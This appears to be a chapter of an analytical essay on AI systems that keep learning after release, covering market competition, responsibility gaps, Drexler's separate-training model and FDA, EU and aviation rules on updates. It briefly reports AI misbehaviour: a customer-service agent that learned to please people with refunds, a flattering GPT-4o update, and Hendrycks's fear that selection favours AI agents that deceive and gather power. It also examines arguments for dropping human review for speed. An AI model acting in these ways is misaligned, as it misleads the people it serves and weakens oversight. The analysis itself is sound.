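Search is a good place to measure the loop, because each click shows which result a person wanted. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They drew 5,000 queries from a week in April 2020, a thousand from each of five levels of popularity. Cliqz ran them all with the same algorithm and web index, but varied how much of its past click data it used, from 0.1% to 100%. Nearly 600 people then rated the results for about a tenth of the queries, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

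Cliqz's results for popular queries were similar in quality to Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. Its results for rare queries, which people made about once a week, were much worse but still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so Cliqz was weak on most searches.

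This is good evidence that data gives a lasting lead where unusual cases are common. It doesn't show that more data would have brought Cliqz level with Google, whose algorithm may also handle rare queries better. (Cliqz announced that it was closing soon after the experiment.)

Other studies found smaller effects. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen in which clicks on a Chinese search engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6% after it lost access to data from the market leader. They also cite work by Bajari and colleagues on Amazon, where a longer history made predictions more accurate, but with diminishing gains.

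Klein and colleagues favour requiring large search engines to share their data. Hagiu and Wright see a possible drawback, because an entrant that expects to receive the leader's data next year has less reason to attract customers with low prices this year. In their model, customers can end up worse off when the entrant's product is good enough to pressure the leader but not to win without the data.

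None of these studies compares a system that learns immediately with one that learns later. The Cliqz experiment varied how much data the search engine used, but not how soon it used that data. A company that records every click and retrains a frozen model each quarter can keep much of its data lead. The loop is therefore a strong reason to keep records, but continual learning adds to the lead only when this week's data is much more useful than last quarter's, as it can be in advertising.

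### A game in which both firms end up worse off

In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, the firm that creates the most value always wins, so competition does no damage. But the model leaves out harm to people outside the market, and accidents at one firm that scare away the other firm's customers. A simple game shows what can happen when learning causes these kinds of harm.

Two firms each decide whether to keep their system fixed or let it learn in use. If both stay fixed, each earns $5 million a year. A firm that learns alone earns 8 and leaves its rival with 2. If both learn, neither gains on the other, and accidents and public distrust reduce their earnings to 3 each. The last two columns of the table charge a learning firm for the harm it causes:

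| The firm's choice | The rival's choice | No charge | Charge of 2 | Charge of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learning | Fixed | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed | Learning | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning | Learning | 3 | 1 | −1 |

Without a charge on learning, a firm whose rival stays fixed earns 8 by learning and 5 by staying fixed. If the rival learns, the firm earns 3 by learning and 2 by staying fixed. Learning earns more in both cases, so both firms learn and earn 3 each, although each would earn 5 if both stayed fixed. A charge of 4 reduces what a firm earns by learning to 4 if its rival stays fixed and −1 if its rival learns. Staying fixed still earns 5 and 2 in those cases, so both firms stay fixed.

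With a charge of 2, each firm still wants to learn if the other won't, because it gets 6 instead of 5. If the other firm will learn, it prefers to stay fixed and get 2 instead of 1. One firm therefore learns and the other stays fixed. Each would prefer to be the learner, so each has a reason to announce early and publicly that it is going ahead. To keep both firms fixed, the charge has to exceed 3, the amount a firm gains before the charge by being the only one to learn.

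Real firms also meet more than once. Suppose each promises to stay fixed for as long as the other does. A firm that breaks the promise earns 8 for one year and 3 in every year after that. If a dollar next year is worth d dollars today, keeping the promise pays when:

5/(1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d/(1 − d)

This holds when d is at least 0.6, as it should be for any firm planning a few years ahead. But each firm must be able to see whether the other is keeping its word, and outsiders know little about how often AI companies update their models.

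The numbers in the table are invented, and the result depends on them. If two learning firms earned 6 each, competition would leave both better off than if they had stayed fixed. The game also leaves out what users gain from better products, and it allows only two choices. A firm that retrains and tests its model every month might earn almost as much as a lone learner while causing little of the harm. A designer should ask whether her own company has that option before she accepts that the game describes her situation.

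Firms can lose from learning even without accidents. Hagiu and Wright found that when two firms learn differently and are closely matched, their combined profits are lower than if neither had anything left to learn. The lost profit goes to their customers, and a regulator would have no reason to object.

### Gwern's case for agents

Some writers expect competition to favour adaptive systems whatever any one company decides. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents, which act for themselves, will beat tools, which give people answers to act on, in both speed and intelligence.

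Requiring a person to approve each action limits how fast an AI system can work. If approval takes up half the time of every trade, a trading firm with an infinitely fast algorithm is still only twice as fast as before, and a rival that removes the person can be much faster. Review limits the speed of updates in the same way. If a company needs one day to train a new version and three days to review it, instant training would only shorten the cycle from four days to three, so the review becomes the obvious thing to cut.

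The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer knows that a part fails somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees and wants to find the temperature to the nearest degree. She would need something like a thousand tests if she chose temperatures at random, but only ten if she always tested the middle of the remaining range. Gwern's examples include AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which first learned to imitate human players and then became far stronger by playing against itself.

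Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so it should never do worse than a tool. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The same argument could be made for a learning system, which can always decline to update, but this helps only if the system can tell which updates to decline. The customer-service agent that learned to please people with refunds didn't have the data to tell.

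His prediction about acting has largely held up, since companies now sell agents that write code and carry out long tasks. But most of these agents run on frozen models. AlphaGo also practised in simulation, where a bad move hurt nobody. His argument therefore supports letting a system explore before release more than it supports letting it change afterwards. He concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

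### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues more broadly, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how fast variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks lists adaptability among the traits that would help an agent spread. He also fears that competition will favour agents that deceive people and gather power, whether or not anyone intended it.

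Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that he offered verbal arguments where biologists and economists would use a formal model. Hendrycks does cite one, the Price equation, which describes how a trait becomes more or less common. For a trait that a system either has or lacks, and that every copy inherits, it reduces to:

new share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

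Here p is the share of systems that keep learning, and a and b are the average numbers of copies people make of a learning system and a fixed one. If half the systems learn, with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the learners' share rises to 54.5% in one generation. If accidents make buyers wary and a falls to 0.9, the share drops to 47.4%. Developers can also interfere with inheritance. If a is 1.2 again but they switch off learning in one in ten of the new learning copies, the share falls slightly, to 49.1%.

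In the last case, as in the first, selection favours learning systems, but their share falls because developers have interfered with inheritance. The result depends on what buyers, courts and developers do, so Hendrycks's three conditions don't determine which kind of system will spread.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find Hendrycks's argument unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. Sheepdogs, for example, evolved under people who chose which dogs to breed, and they herd sheep instead of eating them. Hendrycks answers that people will do less and less of the choosing as they hand decisions to AI systems, including decisions about the next generation of those systems. This would weaken the comparison with sheepdogs, but he presents the scenario as speculation.

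One of his own examples supports a narrower conclusion, that competition favours products whose makers improve them quickly. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and he notes that browsers now change every week. But engineers write and release those changes, so the example doesn't show that competition favours products that change themselves.

### Could readable updates lose the race?

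In 2026, some AI safety researchers applied this reasoning to the choice between agents with legible, bounded updates and agents with illegible, unbounded ones. They thought leading companies were fairly unlikely to offer the public the second kind, especially if agents with readable notes could do most office work. But they expected somebody to release one as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If it proved much more capable, other companies might feel forced to follow.

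The newsletter Pathways AI describes continual learning in current agents as "entirely explicit", meaning that it consists of text files. Much of what experts know never gets into text, even after long and careful interviews. The newsletter therefore predicts that companies will develop nightly weight updates for each team or organisation. Developers could then average the weights of the separate copies, which often keeps much of what each one has learned. The largest firms would gain the most, because privacy and security concerns would prevent rival firms from pooling their copies.

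This explains why companies would want such a method, but the same essay lists obstacles to developing one, including forgetting and the small amount of data that any single user provides.

The size of the performance gap matters most. If an agent with readable notes completes 70% of a company's tasks and an opaque one completes 72%, few managers will give up the ability to inspect and delete what their agent has learned, but many would if the opaque agent completed 90%. AI companies can also use opaque learning without releasing it. They can keep the learning agent inside the laboratory for the hardest research and sell tested snapshots of it, which to customers is the same as periodic retraining.

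Open-weight releases weaken one remedy, a charge like the one in the two-firm game, because it is difficult to collect from thousands of people who have downloaded a model and continued its training. But a customer who downloads a model can keep it unchanged for ten years, whatever its maker does next.

### What the laboratories predicted

Statements from the laboratories have added to the pressure. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to general AI. In August of that year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said his company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

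Others thought a solution might not matter much. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expected that simply enlarging existing systems would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that language models would transform the world even without a solution.

By late 2026, Douglas's forecast had not come true in any strong sense. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in September, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was asked why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. He said one reason was that continual learning might turn out to be extremely hard. He thought this unlikely, but he clearly regarded the problem as unsolved. In October, Google's researchers were still calling released models largely static.

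No company has shown a general model that keeps changing its weights for months, retains its old abilities and stays safe. A designer who postponed a frozen product in January to wait for such a model would have lost a year. A defender of the forecast could still point to memory features that many people now use, or to Cursor's live training, because "satisfying" is a loose standard.

These predictions also come from people whose companies compete for investors and staff. In the game with a charge of 2, a firm gains by convincing its rival that it will go ahead, whether or not its system is ready. A designer should therefore ask for results before she changes her plans in response to a competitor's announcement.

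### Customers who want yesterday's behaviour

Many customers prefer products that stay the same. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," said Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI systems at IBM, in an interview with the company. He said that AI companies rely on fixed weights to earn trust, and that a model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. That would make faults hard to reproduce, since the support engineer's copy may no longer do what the customer's copy did. Goodhart has an interest in this view because IBM sells frozen models, but users with no such interest also protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

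A customer can calculate what a stable model is worth to it. Suppose a company has built its product on a rented model and spends $2,000 checking the product each time the model changes. With two new versions a year, it spends $4,000. If the model changed every five hours, the company would need 1,752 checks a year, at a total of about $3.5 million, and would either stop checking or find another supplier. If it could automate each check for $2, it would spend about $3,500 a year and could accept the faster model. Whether a continually learning product can find business customers therefore depends heavily on how cheaply they can test it.

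Customers may also worry about becoming dependent on a product that has learned their habits. In Hagiu and Wright's model, customers anticipate this, so a firm whose product learns about each customer separately has to offer better prices than one whose product learns from everyone together. It therefore earns less, even though it wins the market under the same conditions.

Liability works like the charge in the game, provided that courts or regulators make the firm pay for most of the harm. The risk to a firm's reputation can have the same effect without a court. Transformer notes that malicious users could easily make chatbots racist if the chatbots updated their weights after every piece of feedback, and companies avoid that embarrassment by freezing the weights. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o before releasing it, but the updated model was flattering, and the company had to apologise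 publicly and hurriedly restore the earlier version.

These pressures differ from one market to the next. A video app gets millions of clicks an hour and loses little from a bad recommendation, so its owner has good reason to fear a rival whose system learns faster. A hospital has few cases, expensive checks and much to lose from a bad update, so a supplier may win its business by promising that the system won't change before the next agreed test.

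## Testing the claim that there is no alternative

A supplier who promises a hospital a system that won't change between agreed tests assumes that such a system can do the job. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that fixed systems can't do a growing number of tasks, including automated medical diagnosis. If he is right, designers have to accept the risks of systems that learn in use, and often nobody can fairly be blamed when something goes wrong.

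### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from the ordinary view that whoever has control over a machine is responsible for what it does. An operator has control because she can learn from the manual what the machine will do. If she burns down her house with an ordinary candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

New programming methods, he argues, have steadily reduced the programmer's control:

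| Method | What the programmer can still do | What she has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Read, explain and change every line | Nothing |
| Expert system | Inspect and correct every fact and rule | Control over the order in which the program uses them |
| Neural network | Choose its layout, inputs and outputs, and test the result | The ability to read what it has stored |
| Reinforcement learning in use | Choose the learning procedure, and perhaps prove that it will do well in the end | The chance to test a finished version, because the system keeps changing |
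| Genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection | Decide which programs survive | Authorship of the code |
| Autonomous agent | Design it before release | Sight of what it does, so she may learn of a fault too late |

A system that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, and some will turn out badly. Its designer therefore has to permit some errors.

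Supervision often can't catch these errors. The machine may have information that its operator lacks, as a radar-based flight control system does, or it may act too fast for anyone to follow. Matthias also describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, where requiring one to check each diagnosis would defeat the system's purpose.

Despite these reasons to avoid such machines, Matthias argues that "we cannot do without such systems". He thinks that planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complex and changeable for simpler, fixed programs, and that most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone. He concludes that society will use machines that nobody controls well enough to be held responsible for them. He calls this a responsibility gap and wants morality and law to deal with it.

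### What the necessity premise leaves out

Matthias supports this premise with examples but no measurements. He also compares learning machines only with "simpler, statically programmed machines", so he covers only the first and fourth rows of the table. A frozen network belongs in the third row, since engineers can test a finished version of it.

Most of his examples don't need a system that keeps learning while in use. The cancer system has to learn what cancer cells look like, but his description doesn't require it to keep changing in the clinic. His imagined Mars rover does learn during its mission, by storing pictures of the ground with a record of how hard each stretch was to cross. Engineers on Earth could use those records to prepare and test an update, much as NASA updated Curiosity.

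Matthias's most direct argument for learning in use concerns an office tower with ninety floors, sixteen lifts and a week-long conference on floor 34. The lift controller should leave idle cars at that floor during the conference and stop when it ends. Matthias says that only a system that learns where it operates can do this. But a written rule could count the calls from each floor over the past hour and send idle cars to the busiest ones. It would adjust within about an hour of the conference starting or ending. The rule would stay the same, and only the counts it uses would change. The building's manager could also enter the conference in the controller's calendar a month ahead.

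In another of Matthias's examples, a learning lift leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias says the manufacturer could not have predicted or averted this. It couldn't have predicted that particular wait, but its engineers could have foreseen that minimising the average wait might strand someone, like the woman on the nineteenth floor earlier, even with a frozen controller. A fixed rule that sends the nearest available car to any call older than three minutes would probably have prevented the executive's long wait, whatever the controller had learned.

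### Who answers for what a machine has learned

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that learning machines make blame harder to assign. But they think that Matthias describes only one of four problems, and that even this one is not entirely new. The problem he describes arises when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Large organisations have long produced such cases, because many people each contribute a little to the harm.

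The other three problems concern explanation and duty. A doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis she reached with a system's help. A public agency may be unable to explain a decision that relied on a private firm's software. Engineers may not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A frozen network can cause all these problems, so freezing a system does not settle who is responsible for it.

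Some philosophers find the gap in blame tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it can accept similar accidents with AI if makers reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI, and they worry that this standard would leave engineers to judge their own work. Courts have been moving away from a similar practice in medical negligence cases, where they used to rely on doctors' opinions alone.

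Another reply is that whoever chooses to deploy an unpredictable machine is responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci defend a version of this. They argue that a military commander with enough knowledge and training can fairly be blamed if he knowingly deploys an unpredictable system and it unlawfully kills civilians. The same applies to a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about developers, who have less power over such decisions.

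This seems right, and it weakens Matthias's point about statistics. He says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't guarantee against errors or help settle responsibility. But a company that installs 1,000 lifts on those terms knows that about thirty will fall short, and it has knowingly accepted this even though it can't say which thirty.

The reply is less convincing when the person deploying the machine had no acceptable alternative. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of their dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe system to choose instead. A company that claims it had no alternative therefore gets both a reason to deploy its system and an excuse if the system causes harm, so others should ask it for evidence of this.

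### Learning in one place and acting in another

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes an option that Matthias overlooks. A person learns and acts with the same brain, but one computer can do a job while a separate one learns how to do it better. Copying a file then transfers the new skill to the working computer. Developers can therefore retrain the system periodically on the pooled experience of many working machines and test each version before releasing it.

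Drexler's main example is self-driving cars. When he wrote, Tesla was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and the cars' records went into a central development process. N machines gather experience N times as fast as one, and the training cost per machine is only 1/N of the total. He adds that if engineers promptly correct the cause of each new error, any one machine's chance of encountering a given error is at most 1/N.

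That limit depends on how quickly they correct it. Suppose a firm runs 2,000 lift controllers, and a certain error would occur in each building about once a year. If the firm could fix the error everywhere as soon as it appeared, only one building would suffer it, so each building's risk would be 0.05%. If training, testing and installing the fix takes a week, about 38 more buildings will suffer the error in the meantime, and the risk rises to about 2%. That is still far lower than if each controller learned only from its own mistakes, in which case about 63% of the buildings would suffer the error within a year.

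Delay becomes a serious objection when a machine will meet the same problem again before the tested fix arrives, and the results will be serious. The loss of local knowledge is a separate objection. Drexler's advantages come from machines that do similar work, so the machines in the other 1,999 buildings don't help with a lesson that holds in only one. The firm can still train and test a separate version for that building, but it can't spread the cost across the others.

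Competition is another difficulty because a rival that skips the tests can release sooner, and in the two-firm game this leaves both firms worse off. Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to let machines make tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But a fast decision doesn't require fast learning. A frozen program can choose a trade in a thousandth of a second even if its next version isn't released until the weekend.

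Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted AI development quite well, although language models were very different from what he had expected. Developers usually train a language model, freeze it and then release it, which supports his judgment. Agents that write notes for themselves fit his model less well, because the same system both learns and acts.

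### Six questions for anyone who claims necessity

Anyone who says that a system has to learn in use should be able to answer six questions:

| Question | An answer that supports learning in use | An answer that supports something else |
|---|---|---|
| What measured loss follows from freezing? | A frozen copy does clearly worse on the same work | The loss is small, or nobody has measured it |
| Is drift faster than a tested release cycle? | The frozen copy becomes inadequate before a tested replacement can arrive | The replacement arrives in time, or would if releases were quicker |
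| Would readable memory do? | The system has the right note and still fails | Notes remove most of the loss |
| Can learning run separately? | The machine has no link to a training centre, or needs the lesson too soon | Records can go out and tested versions can come back |
| Can the task be narrowed? | The changing cases are the reason for having the system | People or fixed rules can handle those cases |
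| Who bears the loss? | Users, through injury or lost money or time | The company, through a smaller market share |

A fair test of the first question compares a system that learns every day with a frozen system that its makers retrain at sensible intervals. The update-interval formula can suggest how long the intervals should be. A frozen system that has not been updated for three years is too weak a comparison, because the learning system will often beat it. The measurement should also include the learning system's own mistakes.

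A smaller market share can give a company good reason to want faster learning, but it is a poor reason for users to accept more risk unless they also get a better product.

### The lift group

Suppose that 300 people attend the conference in the office tower and each takes four lift trips a day, out of 20,000 daily trips in the whole building. If a frozen controller makes them wait 60 seconds per trip instead of 30, together they lose ten hours a day, or 50 hours over a five-day conference. The average wait across the building rises by only 1.8 seconds, so waits on the affected floor should be measured separately.

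Suppose the rule that sends idle cars to the busiest floors cuts the extra wait from 30 seconds to five. The total loss then falls to about eight hours over the five days, which is the most a learning controller could save. But a learning system, like its engineers, can be too slow to keep up with a change. If the controller needs two days to adapt to the conference, it can save at most five hours, and it may lose some of those by still sending cars to floor 34 after the conference ends.

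Lasting changes, such as a new tenant, leave enough time for retraining. The lifts can send their records to a central computer, which can simulate thousands of days overnight, so updates could be released weekly instead of quarterly. Passengers lose time in the meantime, but usually only seconds. The answers therefore don't support letting the lift controller rewrite its own weights, although Matthias chose this case to show that learning in use is indispensable. At most, they support small adjustments within fixed limits, such as a running estimate of how long passengers take to board.

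### Radar and jamming

A military aircraft's electronic-warfare system detects enemy radar and transmits signals to disrupt it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says current systems first identify the radar and then choose a countermeasure that engineers programmed in advance. This worked better when radars were fixed analogue machines. Digital radars are programmable, so they can behave in unknown ways, and future ones may adapt to the jamming.

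DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme aimed to counter such radars in real time. The system has to separate an unknown radar signal from other hostile, friendly and neutral signals and identify the threat it poses. It then generates a jamming signal and assesses from the radar's behaviour whether the jamming worked. DARPA's now-completed BLADE programme had similar aims for enemy radio communications. It was meant to replace slow laboratory work with systems that adapt in the field. The official summaries of both programmes give reasons why fixed responses are becoming less effective, but no figure for how often they fail.

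The second question depends on how quickly a system can be reprogrammed as well as on the speed of drift, and the United States Air Force has been working to make reprogramming faster. During the Cold War, a new signal had to go back to a laboratory, and the fix took weeks to months to reach the field, according to Breaking Defense (2025). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, the commander of the unit responsible says that reprogramming used to happen perhaps once or twice a year. His predecessor wanted updates to go out within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat anywhere in the world, according to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023). Breaking Defense notes that this would be much harder for equipment with decades-old electronics.

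Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *F-16 Receives In-Flight Software Update During Recent Flight Test* describes a fighter that received new threat data in flight, by satellite, from a laboratory hundreds of miles away. According to The War Zone's *Electronic Warfare System On Air Force F-16 Gets Capability Update In Flight*, the test showed that a pilot could then identify a previously unknown threat in near real time. The laboratory prepared the update and the aircraft used it, which is Drexler's arrangement working at high speed.

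Three hours is still far too long during an attack. A missile flying at one kilometre a second covers 50 kilometres in 50 seconds. If the radar guiding it changes its signal during the flight, no laboratory can help in time, so the aircraft has to find a response by itself. The crew suffers the loss if the aircraft fails to adapt, so the case for adapting during an encounter is strong.

An aircraft can adapt during an encounter without keeping what it learned for the next one. A frozen program could search for a good jamming signal during the encounter, record the result and begin its next flight unchanged. The laboratory could then study the recording and send a tested lesson to every aircraft. Defense News' *Pentagon looks to adaptive EW systems to thwart future adversaries* (2016) describes a system that can reuse a technique in future encounters if the aircraft's own systems still work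 properly after trying it. Keeping an untested lesson on board makes more sense when the aircraft has no link and is likely to meet the same radar again before it reconnects.

Lasting lessons also give the enemy a chance to deceive the system. DARPA's design measures its success by how the enemy's radar behaves, and the enemy controls that. A radar crew could pretend that an ineffective jamming technique had blinded their radar, so that the aircraft would rely on it in a later battle. If untested lessons expire when the aircraft lands, the deception lasts for only one flight.

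The designer can also narrow the task by letting the system learn which jamming signal to send while fixed rules keep it off the frequencies that friendly forces use. DARPA wanted software made of modules that engineers could change or remove with little effect on the rest, which would make it easier to withdraw a learning module that behaved badly.

### An office agent that has to learn a firm's habits

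Suppose an agent that handles a firm's paperwork does 40 tasks a day. Twelve of them depend on some habit of the firm, such as sending large invoices to a particular manager or never calling one client before 10 a.m. If the agent knows none of these habits and each mistake takes ten minutes to correct, the staff will lose two hours a day for as long as the agent learns nothing.

A readable memory file could remove most of it. If the firm has 150 such habits, explaining each one once takes 25 hours in total. At two hours a day, the firm recovers that time in less than three weeks. When a habit changes, someone edits a line. The firm could write down some of the habits before the agent starts, but people often notice a habit only when a newcomer breaks it. This is a good case for learning in use, in the wide sense that includes memory updates.

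The need for some corrections that notes can't prevent doesn't by itself justify changing the weights. Suppose that a tenth of the corrections concern things that nobody manages to put into a note, such as the right tone for a difficult client. They take 12 minutes a day, or 50 hours over 250 working days. At $60 an hour, that is $3,000 a year. If monthly training and testing cost $24,000 a year, the firm would spend less by continuing to make the corrections. A company with 100 such agents would lose $300,000 a year, and one trained model might serve them all. The dispute over context and weights is partly about how large the share of such corrections will be.

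The agent can also ask when it is unsure. Drexler argues that asking people for advice will often be economical, particularly when many copies of a system share the answer. Answers about the firm's private habits should be shared only among the copies working there, but if there are twenty, one answer can still keep all of them from making the same mistake.

Neither kind of learning has to take effect immediately. A manager can approve new notes before the agents load them. This also guards against wrong notes like those the company-data system stored when its gate was off. If the larger company decides to train the weights as well, it can retrain them periodically on the month's corrections.

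## Approving and supervising a system that will change

A manager who reads an office agent's notes before they take effect approves each update separately. Regulators have traditionally treated products similarly, requiring a new application whenever a change could affect safety. This works for a product that changes every few years. But if a medical program could improve every month, its maker would have to apply all year round or leave an inferior version in use. Some regulators therefore approve certain changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

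### The American plan for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this advance approval a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The agency's current guidance for manufacturers is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it first issued in final form in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025.

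A company whose program looks for collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays might want to retrain it every six months. The company's plan would need a list of intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The FDA recommends that the company keep its list of planned changes short and make each one specific enough to test. The company has to state how often it expects to make changes and whether a person or the software will implement them. It must also state whether every hospital will get the same version and, if not, which local conditions justify the difference.

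The protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the program and test it against a pass mark set in advance. The company must not test the program on X-rays used to train it. The test X-rays should generally come from several hospitals that supplied no training data. Testing this way would have revealed the flaw in the pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals.

A plan can cover some changes but not others:

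| What the company wants to do | Can the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new X-rays of adults to find more collapsed lungs | Yes |
| Accept images from another make of X-ray machine | Yes |
| Claim better results for elderly patients after retraining on more of their X-rays | Possibly, since they belong to the group already approved |
| Use the program on children | Probably not, since the approval was for adults |
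| Look for lung cancer as well | No, since this gives the program a new purpose |

If a retrained version passes, the company records the change and releases it without another application. If it fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Lowering the pass mark would change the plan, which generally requires a new application. The recommendations aren't binding, but a company that departs from its approved plan will generally be selling an illegal device, which the agency can seek to seize. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that makers also have labeling and quality control duties. The label should tell users that the program has a change plan and that updates may change how it performs.

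Two further rules make it harder for standards to slip. The first is that the original device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, as FDA explains in its slides on generative AI, so a company can't sell a poor program on the promise of improving it later. The second applies to the many makers who get permission by showing that their device is equivalent to one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare its own device with the version FDA originally cleared, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application.

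The weakness is that the company judges whether its own updates pass. The agency doesn't intend to review changes again if they follow the company's plan, so a badly chosen pass mark can do harm for years. If the program finds 95% of collapsed lungs at first and the pass mark is 90%, it could get worse with every release and still pass. The plan should therefore also limit how far any version's performance may fall below the original's.

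### How far approved devices learn in use

A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, which FDA also calls continuous learning. FDA will consider such plans, but it describes this as an evolving area, suggests firm limits on what the updates can do, and advises companies to discuss them before applying.

In practice, approved devices seem to have learned very little after release. When the agency first proposed advance approval in 2019, the AI programs it had authorised were typically locked, its word for frozen. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 2% of approved AI devices had reported an update that involved retraining on new data, while nearly a quarter had reported new functions or marketing claims. The share that have been retrained could be higher now, because these figures predate the final guidance and a company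 may retrain a program without mentioning it publicly.

Wu and colleagues also tested networks that detect collapsed lungs, measuring the probability that a network scores a sick patient higher than a healthy one. This probability fell by as much as 0.18 at new hospitals. Retraining on local X-rays recovered up to 0.23, but the retrained networks did considerably worse at the original hospital. This is a good reason to allow different versions at different hospitals, though each would need its own test data.

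### European rules on changes fixed in advance

The European Union's AI Act covers many more products. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the Act's preamble explains adaptiveness as an ability to learn in use. The word "may" means that a frozen network is an AI system too.

The Act's stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. They don't cover an ordinary office agent unless a company uses it for such a purpose. For high-risk systems that keep learning, Article 15 requires developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a hiring system that learns from the careers of the people it recommended has no data on how the other applicants would have done. The employer could reduce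 this bias by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the system ranked low.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its purpose. When a system keeps learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. Those documents must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

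This resembles the American plan, but often with less outside scrutiny. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and lending, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can both write and approve the list of permitted changes. The Act sets no numerical limit on how much a system may change. A careful provider would set its own limits, since a regulator investigating an accident will want to know why the provider expected the changes to be safe.

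None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Aircraft

Aviation authorities are even more cautious. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its guidance to models that finish learning before approval and then stay frozen. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes "learned AI", which is fixed before it flies, from "learning AI", which changes in service. It treats assuring the safety of each as a separate problem and proposes to proceed in small steps.

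The safety target explains much of this caution. On a large airliner, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of 3/n given earlier, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. Engineers instead rely on backup systems and on arguments about how the parts work, and updating a system in service could invalidate those arguments.

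The X-15 adapted in flight, but it was a research aircraft with a volunteer test pilot. An airline that wants its software to improve can use Drexler's arrangement and have computers on the ground do the learning.

### Releasing an update

Regulators decide which changes a company may make, but the company still has to stop bad versions from reaching patients. Suppose the X-ray company's program reads 6,000 images a day. The company might release an update in the following order.

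Before training, the engineers limit what may change. They could freeze most of the network and let its alarm threshold move only within a narrow range. The software should reject any version outside that range, however well it scores on tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests similar limits for language models, and re-evaluating a model whenever it moves too far from the tested version. It also suggests keeping the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from those that learn. The Initiative admits that neither idea is fully developed, and nobody has a reliable way to find all the safety-related weights in a large model.

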